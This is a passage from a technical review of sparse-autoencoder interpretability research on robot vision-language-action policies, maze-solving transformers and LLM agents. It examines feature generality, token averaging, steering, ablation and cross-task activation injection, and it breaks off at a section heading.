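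At most 59 of the 16,384 features in the dictionary (0.36 percent) kept their names at the unseen starting states. Ahmed and colleagues describe this result as "many general basis features", but the share is no larger than in the result they criticise. The two shares measure different things, because MIND can only name features that match its list, and this count covers only a few token positions. Still, the figures don't show that most OpenVLA features become general once the tokens are kept apart.

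Ahmed and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation on one task from each of four suites, checking whether the names given to concepts still held when the same objects were rearranged. Names held for 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for single coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions. This is a good test of whether a name still holds in a new layout, but it can't show that two tasks share a feature.

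Image tokens provide some further evidence of sharing. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports SAE features associated with a type of failure it calls state hallucination. Similar patterns of feature activity appeared around these failures in different tasks and scenes. However, a feature could track what the failures have in common without representing any particular object or action.

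### Three invented features

Coverage and precision can rank the same features very differently. Suppose ten tasks have ten episodes each, and every episode lasts 100 frames. The gripper closes once per episode, and "gripper closing next" is true for the ten frames before that, or 1,000 frames in all. Consider three features:

- The arm feature fires whenever the robot's arm is visible, which is on all 10,000 frames.
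- The closing feature fires on nine of the ten relevant frames in every episode. In half the episodes it also starts one frame too early, so it fires on 950 frames, 900 of them correct.
- The soup feature fires on all ten relevant frames, but only in the task where the robot picks up soup. It fires on 100 frames, all of them correct.

The table measures precision and recall against "gripper closing next". The last two columns apply the classifiers of Swann and colleagues, leaving out magnitude.

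| Feature | Coverage | Precision | Recall | General, LIBERO weights | General, DROID weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Closing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Soup | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The arm feature has full coverage but is useless as a part of a task. It is equally active whether the robot is grasping soup or releasing a bowl, so no other part of the network could use it to tell these actions apart. The DROID classifier would still label it general, and if "arm visible" were on MIND's list of concepts, the feature would match it with perfect precision and recall. A concept has to vary between frames or tasks to count as a factor.

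We would most like to find the closing feature, but the LIBERO classifier labels it as memorised. At full coverage, a feature needs about 1.3 onsets per episode to reach a 0.5 probability of being general, unless its magnitude is large. An event that happens once per episode therefore tends to count as memorised even if it happens in every task. Swann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and think they have probably undercounted general features. Their example is a feature that fires near the beginning of 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, apparently when the arm is in its home position. The formula gives this feature a probability of only 0.27, based on its reported statistics.

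Low coverage is also a poor reason to rule out features for particular objects. For example, one DROID feature fires when the robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is made of metal, glass, paper or plastic. It fires in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, including some where the robot opens a pot. The classifier labels it memorised because it fires in only 23 percent of episodes and, in those, stays on almost throughout. But a factored representation would need features like this one, and they would often have low coverage because most objects appear in only a few tasks.

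MIND has the opposite weakness. The soup feature passes MIND's rule with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10, and it would pass again from new starting positions in the same ten tasks. It would fail only in a new task without soup. The low recall requirement also lets many narrow features share one name. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' failure detector uses 4,425 named features for 31 concepts, or about 143 per concept. These could include separate features for closing the gripper on soup, on a bowl and on a plate, and we couldn't tell from the number of names.

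### What averaging over tokens removes

One experiment directly tests the disagreement over averaging on a running robot policy, although it uses a different set of tokens. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained SAEs on the action tokens of several VLAs. When they averaged π0.5's 50 action tokens before encoding and put the reconstruction back into the network, the policy's success rate across the four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the SAE explained more than 95 percent of the variance in its input.

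The SAE can score highly because it is graded on reconstructing the average of the token vectors, which omits the differences between them. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.5)$, the same as for two identical tokens at $(0.5,0.5)$. An SAE that reconstructs this average perfectly still cannot distinguish the two cases. If the network then receives $(0.5,0.5)$ at both positions, it loses any information it had encoded in the difference between the two vectors.

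The damage varied between policies. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, succeeded 80 percent of the time with a separate code for each token and 7 percent with averaging. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, hardly changed, and X-VLA improved from 51 to 80 percent. The collapse in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the original activations. Grant and colleagues don't list π0.5 among the policies that recovered.

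This result shows that averaging can remove information a policy needs, but it doesn't show that averaging produced the memorised labels. In the π0.5 backbone, Swann and colleagues averaged mostly image patches, and they didn't replace the activations with the reconstruction. Grant and colleagues attribute the collapse to losing the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Yet some of Swann and colleagues' averaged features follow these phases.

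Averaging over image patches probably hides small objects. If a soup can covers six of 768 patches, a feature with strength 1 on those patches has an average strength of about 0.008. A feature for a background that fills most of the image is weakened far less. Since the SAE keeps only the 100 strongest features, it may drop the soup can feature and keep the scene feature, which will then look memorised. On their project page, Swann and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the time step is the natural unit for robot data, because each action responds to a whole observation. That unit suits features for phases of movement better than features for objects.

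Swann and colleagues also tried an intermediate version that kept about 21 instruction tokens separate but still averaged the patches of each camera image. They found the resulting features harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer showed signs of generality. One feature fired on the instruction's nouns but not its verbs, while others fired on words such as "the" and "and". This is some evidence against the idea that separating tokens is enough, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because the image patches were still averaged.

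### The policy, the dictionary or the label

Some of the memorisation may be real. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark that moves the objects slightly, on which OpenVLA failed every LIBERO task and π0.5 succeeded at most 38 percent of the time. They also recorded activations from π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them during another, and the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6 percent of the time. On a physical robot, they moved the object after recording, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without the inserted activations, the same policy went to the new position. The activations therefore specify a path in fixed coordinates, but the policy can compute a different path when the scene changes.

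The dictionary could also make the features narrower than the network's own representation. In LIBERO, the SAE has about 51 features for each of the 40 tasks, and it trained for 100 passes over the same 273,465 frames. It has enough features to give each scene its own, and the limit on active features also favours this. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs from seven random starting points and found the same leading features each time, so those features are probably not accidents of initialisation. But all seven SAEs were trained on the same episodes, so they could all have fitted the peculiarities of those episodes. Training the SAE on some tasks and measuring coverage on the others would be more informative.

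The problem is worse for DROID. π0.5 was trained on about 75,000 episodes, but the SAE was trained on only 2,000 of them. A feature that would fire in 40 of the 75,000 would fire in about one of the 2,000, and it would look like the memory of a single episode. Most instructions in the sample also have only one or two episodes, so it is hard to tell whether a feature is specific to a task or to an episode.

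The results also depend on which labelled examples are used. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) applied the same four statistics to seven robot policies and added three measures of how well a feature anticipates later states and actions. Its classifier sorted features into memorised, reactive (tracking the current state or phase) and predictive. For π0.5, it classified 64 percent of the features in the visual activations as memorised, and 44 percent of those in the action activations. Swann and colleagues had put the share in the backbone at 89 to 97 percent. The two groups examined different layers and used different labelled examples, so none of these figures is a fixed property of π0.5.

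Mai and colleagues compared VLAs with world-action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. LingBot-VA imagines future images before it chooses an action, and only 10 percent of the features in its current visual activations were memorised. In Cosmos Policy, which predicts images and actions together, the figure was 84 percent, higher than for π0.5. Learning to predict the future therefore doesn't reliably come with fewer memorised features. The differences are also hard to interpret because most of the features in some dictionaries were dead. One dictionary for FastWAM, another world-action model, had only 246 live features. Mai and colleagues describe their labels as weak and their evidence as associative.

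No published comparison distinguishes between these explanations. Ahmed and colleagues changed the treatment of tokens, the dictionary's size, the recordings and the definition of success at once, and none of their ablations restores the averaging. It is therefore unproven that averaging alone made the features look memorised. The classifier's bias against events that happen once per episode is better established, because it follows from the published weights.

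### Sharing between task suites

MIND's OpenVLA results also can't show whether the LIBERO suites share features, because Ahmed and colleagues fitted separate dictionaries to LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. If each dictionary contains a feature named "gripper closing next", the shared name doesn't establish that they are the same feature, since their directions were learned separately. Comparing the directions wouldn't settle this either, because OpenVLA was fine-tuned separately for each suite, so the two dictionaries describe different networks.

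Swann and colleagues used one version of π0.5 and one dictionary per layer for all four suites. The four general features they highlight in LIBERO track grasping and placing, carrying, lining up for a grasp and nearing the end of the task. Each fires in more than 99 percent of the 1,693 episodes, so each is absent from at most 16. Since the smallest suite has 379 episodes, all four features must fire in every suite. This is the clearest evidence that the suites share features, although the same study labelled almost all features as memorised.

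## Whether a feature has the same effect in a different task

Those four features fire in every LIBERO suite, but later layers may not use the information they carry. Grant and colleagues varied the instructions they gave to several VLAs and found information in the activations that went largely unused. A linear classifier identified the kind of instruction from π0.5's activations with more than 99 percent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes.

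They found a similar gap with SAE features. Ablating π0.5 features that distinguished tasks involving a concept from other tasks left success on LIBERO-Object at 93 percent, while ablating features that tracked the movement commands reduced it by 14 points. So a feature's firing in tasks involving a concept did not predict that ablating it would affect behaviour. The policy could still be using the concepts, because other features may have made up for the ablated ones.

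### What a test of transfer needs

To show that an effect transfers to another task, researchers have to change the feature while the robot acts. In these tests, called closed-loop rollouts, each movement alters the next camera image, so a small error can grow or the policy can correct it. Measuring how the feature changes the predicted movement on a recorded image would not reveal either outcome.

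The test also needs random directions of equal length as a control, and a task that played no part in choosing the feature. Let $m_i(T)$ be some average measure of behaviour in task $T$ when researchers steer with feature $i$, such as how high the robot lifts an object. Let $m_r(T)$ be the same measure when they add a random direction of equal length. The effect specific to the feature is

$$E_i(T)=m_i(T)-m_r(T)$$

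If researchers chose the feature using task A, its effect transfers to task B when $E_i(B)$ is similar to $E_i(A)$. The success rate is a poor choice for $m$ because many kinds of damage reduce it equally.

### Steering and clamping

Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 with two of their general features, each in three LIBERO tasks, from the tenth time step to the end of the episode. When they added the feature for lining up a grasp, the arm approached the target object and hovered above it without picking it up, whether the task involved a bowl, a moka pot or a can of soup. The feature apparently determined the stage of the movement while the rest of the network determined which object the arm approached, as we would expect from a reusable part.

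Steering with the carrying feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination in all three tasks. In the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

The main text presents these results through trajectories and images, and compares them only with the unsteered policy. Hovering could result from any disturbance that stops the gripper from closing, especially since the policy kept approaching objects even under strong steering. Steering with a random direction of the same length would test this. Skipping the grasp is harder to explain as general damage. However, the SAE's training data covered all 40 tasks, so no task was held out.

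Ahmed and colleagues clamped features in OpenVLA. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, this raised the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named way from 0–25% to 92–100%. The effects are large, but OpenVLA's action tokens mean the same thing in every task, so moving left is the same output whether the robot is carrying soup or a bowl. A feature that directly favours this output would work in every task, even if the policy had learned each task as a separate routine. The clamps are therefore good evidence that features can control movement, but weak evidence that tasks share representations of objects or goals.

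### Running a policy on the reconstruction

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the whole dictionary captures what the policy needs, which steering with a feature doesn't show. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction throughout each episode. Each layer and LIBERO suite had its own SAE, with about 64 features active per token. The table gives averages over the four suites.

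| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, unmodified | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

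At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE misses only 0.1 percent of the variance, but the robot never completes a task. Jin and colleagues attribute this to small errors, which can change the bin OpenVLA selects for an action token and accumulate over the episode. The failed policies typically output almost no movement, so the camera image stays the same and the policy repeats the mistake.

Grant and colleagues found the same problem in OpenVLA, where reconstructions caused complete failure at every layer except the last. The continuous version, OpenVLA-OFT, did much better, which supports this explanation. They got a less favourable result for π0.5 than Jin and colleagues. Success fell from 90 to 81 percent with their own action-expert SAEs, which encoded each token separately.

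Variance explained therefore doesn't reliably show whether a dictionary contains what the policy uses. A rare or weak signal may determine which object the robot grasps while contributing almost nothing to the variance. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in later experiments by editing the original activation instead of replacing it with the reconstruction.

### Suppressing features that change at events

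To decide which features to suppress, Jin and colleagues first reduced the path of the robot's gripper to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay within a fixed distance of the real path. These points tend to mark changes in the movement, such as a grasp or release. Within each task, the researchers grouped similar points by camera images, robot state and progress through the episode. They counted a group as an event if it appeared in at least half the episodes.

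They then looked for features whose activation changes at events. For each feature, they compared its activation in the five steps on either side of a point with a brief peak, a step up and a step down. If $\tilde q$ is one of these shapes, shifted to have an average of zero and scaled to length one, the score at time $t_i$ is

$$s=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}\tilde q(\delta)\,z_{t_i+\delta}\Big)$$

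where $z_t$ is the feature's activation at step $t$. A constant activation scores zero however strong it is, so this ranking would reject a feature that fires whenever the arm is visible.

Jin and colleagues ablated the top five features in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time. They compared these features with those most active on average and with randomly chosen live features. The table shows the resulting success rates for three of the nine layers they tested.

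| Policy and layer | Unmodified | Event-ranked | Most active | Random live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, removing features that change at events did more harm than removing the most active features, so the harm probably doesn't depend only on how much the removal changes the activation. The comparison with random features doesn't control for the size of that change, because removing a weak feature changes the activation less than removing a strong one. We can learn little from the ranking of features in the action expert, because removing any strong feature there stops the robot. Removing a single backbone feature had almost no effect in any of the layers tested, although other features may have carried the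 same information.

Jin and colleagues also compared changes of equal size on 20 tasks. In the action expert, reducing the selected feature to 60 percent of its normal activation lowered success from 99 to 77 percent. An equally large change along a random direction lowered success to 89 percent, so almost half of the drop could come from the size of the change. The random direction was a strong control because they had chosen it from 64 as the one that best followed the events. A direction from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave 79.5 percent, about the same as the SAE feature. In OpenVLA, no direction had a measurable effect at this strength, so the comparison can't establish whether the larger drop from full ablation was specific to the features.

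One of their experiments directly compared tasks. For each policy, they sampled 30 events from LIBERO-10, a suite of ten longer tasks, and chose the highest-scoring feature for each. They then suppressed the feature in the task that contained the event and in a different task:

| Policy | Drop in the original task | Drop in the other task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31, full ablation | 17.8 points | 17.3 points |
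| π0.5 action expert, layer 11, activation reduced to 70 percent | 24.0 points | 26.9 points |

The drops are almost equal, and Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features are involved in stages that tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. This is evidence against the idea that each feature is specific to one task. But the robot may have failed in different ways in the two tasks, which the success rate doesn't measure. If a feature helps with grasping in the first task and releasing in the second, removing it could cause equal drops despite its different roles. Another limitation is that the dictionaries had been trained on both tasks.

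Jin and colleagues amplified a feature of π0.5's action expert to 1.5 times its normal activation while the policy put a bowl on a stove. In 30 new starting positions, the robot lifted the bowl 0.9 cm higher than it did without the change, and 2.2 cm higher than when they amplified a random feature by the same factor. A different feature raised the lift of a milk carton, but no more than a random feature did. They tested each of these features on one object, so we don't know whether the bowl feature would also make the robot lift the carton higher. When they gave the policy an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature no longer increased the lift, so its effect depended on a movement that the policy was already making.

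### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues went further than changing one feature and replaced whole activation vectors. In π0.5, their cross-task injection works as follows:

1. The policy completes a source task A, and the researchers record the activations of its action expert at every time step.
2. They put the policy in the scene of another task, B, usually with the instruction for B.
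3. At each step, they overwrite the activations at all 50 action-token positions in layers 16 and 17 with those recorded at the same step of task A. The image and instruction tokens stay unchanged.
4. The robot carries out the resulting movement, and the process repeats with a new image.

To decide which task the robot is following, they compare its movements with those from normal runs of A and B. At step $t$, the difference in cosine similarity is

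$$\Delta_t=\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^A)-\cos(a_t^{\text{injected}},a_t^B)$$

A positive value means that the movement points more in the direction of A's movement than of B's. The override rate leaves out near-ties, where the two similarities differ by at most $\tau=0.05$:

$$\mathrm{OR}=\Pr\big[\Delta_t>\tau\ \big|\ |\Delta_t|>\tau\big]$$

How ties are treated barely affects the results for π0.5 but changes them for some other policies. The table also gives the rate when every step is counted and $\Delta_t$ only has to be above zero.

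| Policy | Override without ties | Override with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, a three-billion-parameter policy designed for humanoid robots, the figures with ties compare the gripper's velocity instead of the full movement command, so the two columns are not directly comparable. When both figures use movement commands, counting ties lowers X-VLA's rate from 99.8 to 39.5 percent. About 60 percent of its steps were ties, so hardly any of them favoured task A. The injection stopped all five policies from doing task B, but it reliably made only some of them do task A.

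Random vectors of the same length gave π0.5 an override rate of 45.5 percent in 200 episodes, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They also reduced task success from 95 to 30 percent on LIBERO-Goal and from 92 percent to zero on LIBERO-Object. The arm therefore follows A's path because of the content of the recorded activations, not just their size.

Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to its design, in which layers that read from the vision-language model alternate with layers that process only the action tokens. But the intervention was also weaker, because for technical reasons they replaced only what each MLP adds to SmolVLA's residual stream and left the rest intact. Injecting into SmolVLA's action expert alone gave an override rate of 78.6 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for its vision-language model.

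They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm, using one task with a soft toy and a bowl and another with blocks. When they injected activations from the block task, the arm tried to stack the blocks in all 26 trials, even though the instruction was to put the toy in the bowl. When they injected activations from the toy task during the block task, the arm followed the injected task in 18 of 26 trials. In the other 8, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the other task, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 trials.

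When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the injected arm still went to the old position. When they swapped two blocks, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

### Fixed coordinates or playback

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. They acknowledge that the coordinates might instead be relative to the scene and that moving the entire simulated scene would distinguish the two possibilities, but they didn't run that test.

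A simpler explanation is that the injection replays the recorded movements. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, numbered from zero, so layer 17 is the last. An activation there that meant "grasp the toy" couldn't lead the arm to a new position, because there is no later layer to locate the toy in the image.

Their own analysis of π0.5's starting noise, $\varepsilon$, makes this clear. In the source run, the policy's adjustments to the noise add up to $a^A-\varepsilon^A$. Overwriting the last layer makes the network produce those adjustments again, whatever the camera shows, so the new movement is

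$$a^{\text{injected}}=\varepsilon^B+(a^A-\varepsilon^A)$$

If the noise is the same in both runs, the result is exactly $a^A$. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the original noise on the physical arm. The arm would therefore go to the old position whether earlier layers had located the toy by recognising it or by using its usual position. The high override rate for π0.5 shows that these final activations determine the movement, but it can't show how the policy computed them.

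Robustness tests are better evidence about the unmodified policy. Grant and colleagues cite π0.5's low success rate on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark that moves objects slightly, compared with 92 to 98 percent on the original layouts. In their own tests of one LIBERO task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 and 20 of the 25 in the neighbouring groups. These failures suggest that the policy depends on particular layouts, but they don't identify the part responsible. Other researchers they cite attribute this dependence to changes in the visual encoder during fine-tuning. Without injection, π0.5 found the moved object on the physical arm, so the dependence isn't a fixed property of the model.

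### An object and its usual place

Grant and colleagues point out that even successful steering with one feature can't show whether it represents an object or a location when the two vary together in the training data. For example, suppose the soup is always on the left during training and the bowl is always on the right. A feature that means "soup" and a feature that means "reach left" would fire in the same episodes. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl, steering with either feature would send the arm left to the soup.

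Swapping the objects while steering would help show whether the feature means "soup" or "reach left", because the arm should go right in the first case and left in the second. A similar test would help interpret the carrying feature found by Swann and colleagues. It sent the arm to the usual destination in three tasks, but they don't describe moving the basket or plate.

Grant and colleagues changed the object's name in the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and found no significant difference in where π0.5's arm ended up in any of the three suites they tested. A feature that tracks the object's name may therefore have little influence on where the arm goes.

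Jin and colleagues ran a better test on a physical robot. They asked π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips and varied which colour was on which side, so the robot couldn't succeed by repeating one path. Suppressing features in layer 17 of the action expert left the arm farther from the requested chips. This shows that the features affected a movement that depended on finding the chips, but not that they represented colour. Jin and colleagues say they leave reliable control over which colour the robot approaches to future work.

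### From whole activations to single features

Replacing a whole activation gives only weak evidence about a single SAE feature. It changes all 1,024 coordinates at 50 positions, and with them any information about objects, goals and movement, as well as whatever an SAE would miss. If an object feature and a movement feature are both present near the output, the movement feature may determine the result even though the object feature was essential earlier. The features that Swann and colleagues steered were also in layer 5 of the vision-language backbone, so many later layers could combine them with the current image.

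Grant and colleagues found that replacing a small part of an activation can have a quite different effect from replacing all of it. In layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, they replaced only the 20 dimensions that best distinguished goals, using values from another task. The robot still completed its original task every time for three pairs of tasks, and 67 percent of the time for a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions caused complete failure for four of the five pairs. The 20 dimensions carried information about the goal, but changing them didn't redirect the robot.

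Directions in the backbone had more influence over the goal. When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one direction at the instruction positions in layer 2 raised this to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random direction of equal magnitude gave 6, and a direction from another task gave 2. A single direction can therefore select a goal while the rest of the network computes the movement from the current scene. But the researchers computed a separate direction for each task from episodes in the same scene, so each direction could represent either a complete task or a combination of an object and a destination.

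## Findings from maze solvers and language-model agents

In robot data, an object often appears in its usual place, so it is hard to tell whether a feature represents the object or the place. Mazes and text games largely avoid this problem because researchers write the rules, so they know the factors in advance and can vary each one separately. However, the agents are simpler than robot policies.

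### Connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes described in text. The text lists every pair of neighbouring cells joined by a passage, such as (4,4) and (4,5), in random order, with a semicolon after each pair. It then gives the start and the target, and the transformer writes the path cell by cell. The researchers examined two models that encode a token's position differently. "Stan", which learns a separate vector for each position, solved 96.6 percent of mazes. "Terry", which uses a rotary encoding that builds relative position into attention, solved 94.3 percent.

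In both models, attention in the first layer copies information about the two cells to the semicolon that follows them. Spies and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream just after this layer. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction left the models' behaviour unchanged, so the SAE preserved the information that this behaviour depends on.

To find the features for a connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it. This often failed because adding or removing a connection can also change the maze's solution, which changes the features that track the path. They then fitted a decision tree for each connection. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether feature 250 exceeds a certain value. Each tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether the connection had just been listed, and its tests showed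 which features carried that information.

One feature per connection was enough for Terry, but the trees used two for Stan: one specific to the connection and a generic "semicolon" feature that recurred for all connections. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same result. Spies and colleagues speculate that Stan doesn't fully separate a connection from its position in the text. That would fit Stan's learned position vectors, but the researchers compared only one model of each kind.

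They call Stan's arrangement a compositional code, although it isn't factored into reusable cells. Both models have a feature for each pair of cells, rather than one feature for (4,4) and another for (4,5). The list of active features therefore doesn't show that the connections (4,4)–(4,5) and (4,4)–(3,4) share a cell.

Stan seems to build these pairs from individual cells. Spies and colleagues calculated the output of the first-layer attention heads at a semicolon, which is a weighted sum of one vector per cell. After they corrected for the generic feature, this sum closely matched the SAE's direction for the connection. The network therefore adds two parts, and the SAE gives their sum a single feature, as we would expect from a penalty on the number of active features. Later layers may still use the pair as a unit, since finding a path depends on which cells are joined.

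The researchers then switched connection features on and off. To add a passage, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample. They did this at every semicolon, because a passage missing from the maze has no semicolon of its own. To remove a passage, they set its feature to zero. They counted an intervention as successful if the model then acted as though the passage had been added or removed. General damage to the model would rarely cause this, so the lack of a random-direction control matters less here than it did for the hovering robot arm.

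Adding passages worked more often than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possible reason is that the two cells still appear in the text after the feature is removed, so later layers could recover the passage from there.

In Stan, adding a connection through its feature worked in 35 percent of cases, and removing one never worked. The removal tests required a maze text with an extra connection, and Stan fails on texts longer than those it was trained on. Adding a connection through its feature didn't lengthen the text, and Stan could sometimes use more connections than it had ever received at once. The added feature also shared a semicolon with another connection, which never happens in a normal maze text. This is some evidence that features work in new combinations, although most additions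 failed.

The maze study therefore supports a fairly strong claim about one task: the same feature has a predictable effect in many different mazes. Some of the separation comes from the input text, which already lists the connections one by one. Showing reuse across tasks would require a second task on the same maze, such as counting its dead ends, and a test of whether the same features affect the answer.

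### Two rules with the same shapes and buckets

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an agent that has to use the same parts in different pairings. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent moves coloured shapes into four numbered buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on two rules, without telling it which one applied:

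| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent often tries one rule and switches if the game rejects its move. In one episode, it put a triangle in bucket 2, which the game rejected, and then put a triangle in bucket 3. Features associated with triangles were active both times, while features for bucket 3 replaced those for bucket 2. The part for the shape seems to stay fixed while the part for the bucket changes.

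But Tan and colleagues display features in groups rather than individually. The triangle group contains every feature for which at least 75 percent of firings coincide with the choice of a triangle, and the display shows the strongest activation in the group. If the dictionary had one feature for "triangle to bucket 2" and another for "triangle to bucket 3", both would belong to the triangle group and each would also belong to a bucket group. The display would therefore look the same as if shapes and buckets had separate features.

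The dictionary does contain such features. One fires when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and another fires when it correctly sends a square to bucket 2. The two rules produce only eight pairs of shape and bucket, so a dictionary with one feature per pair needs eight features. A dictionary with separate features for the four shapes and four buckets also needs eight. A third rule that sent circles to bucket 2 would help to distinguish the two dictionaries, because only the one with separate features would already cover the new pair.

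The groups are also less selective than their members. With a threshold of 80 percent, the bucket groups fired on every move to their bucket, but when a group fired, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51 percent of the time on average. The SAE was trained partly to predict the agent's action, which encourages features that track actions. Tan and colleagues did not intervene on any feature, so their results don't show whether the agent uses what the features track.

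### A learning signal in three tasks

An agent could also reuse a quantity that it computes while learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such a quantity in Llama 3 70B. The language model's weights were fixed, so it had to learn each task from the examples in its prompt.

The quantity is the temporal-difference (TD) error. In reinforcement learning, $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent compares its old estimate with a better-informed one and moves part of the way towards it:

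$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the TD error and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the first task, the model picks left or right and sees an apple or an orange, for no points. It then picks again and receives points. Suppose its estimate for going left is 2, and its estimate for the best choice after seeing the apple is 6. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the values that Demircan and colleagues used, going left gives

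$$\delta=0+0.99\times 6-2=3.94$$

and the estimate for going left rises from 2 to 2.394. The error is positive even though the model has received no points, because the apple leads to more than it expected. An agent that considered only immediate rewards would have an error of −2 and would lower its estimate to 1.8. The two kinds of learner therefore make different predictions, and Llama's choices fitted the one that looks ahead better.

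Demircan and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama's residual stream and searched for features whose activation correlated with the TD error of a simulated learner. They then ablated the best matches:

| Task | Features ablated | Correlation with TD error | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn points in the apple and orange game | One, in block 34 | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like those of the simulated learner |
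| Predict a simulated learner's moves on a 5 × 5 grid | Four, from block 40 onwards | At least 0.75 | Worse predictions |
| Predict the next word in a random walk on a graph of 15 words | One, in block 64 | Up to 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 percent |

Accuracy in the graph task is low because each word has four equally likely successors, which limits any predictor to 25 percent. The task has no rewards, so its TD error measures how much the model's predictions about which words will appear soon need to change. A simpler signal, the surprise at each step, reached a correlation of only 0.18.

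A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance, and the feature was the best match from 80 dictionaries with 16,384 features each. Searching so many candidates would produce some high correlations by chance. The ablations are better evidence. In the first two tasks, the researchers also ablated the features least correlated with the TD error, and this had little or no such effect. But those features may rarely fire, which would make them weak controls.

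Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every task and every block, so their design can't show that a feature is reused across tasks. They found that a similar quantity recurs across the three tasks, which is often what people mean by a reused computation. Llama might compute that quantity along the same direction each time or along three unrelated ones.

Demircan and colleagues could have checked this, because all their SAEs were trained on the same network, unlike the dictionaries for OpenVLA's separately fine-tuned versions. One test would be to ablate the direction found in the apple and orange game at the same block during the grid task and see whether the predictions get worse. They acknowledge that their SAEs are task-specific and propose training more general ones on a wide range of reinforcement-learning problems.

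Even when an SAE's dictionary wasn't trained for a particular task, showing that a feature is reused requires testing it in more than one task. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B agents with features from pretrained SAEs. They steered a risk-taking feature in a lottery, where agents chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. They steered an altruism feature in an ultimatum game, where agents accepted or rejected a share of 100 tokens. Each feature was therefore used in the game meant to measure the matching trait. Steering the risk feature in a different gamble would test whether it transfers. Steering it in the ultimatum game, where the responder knows the outcome of each answer, would test whether it affects only decisions about risk.

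### Five traits and one disposition

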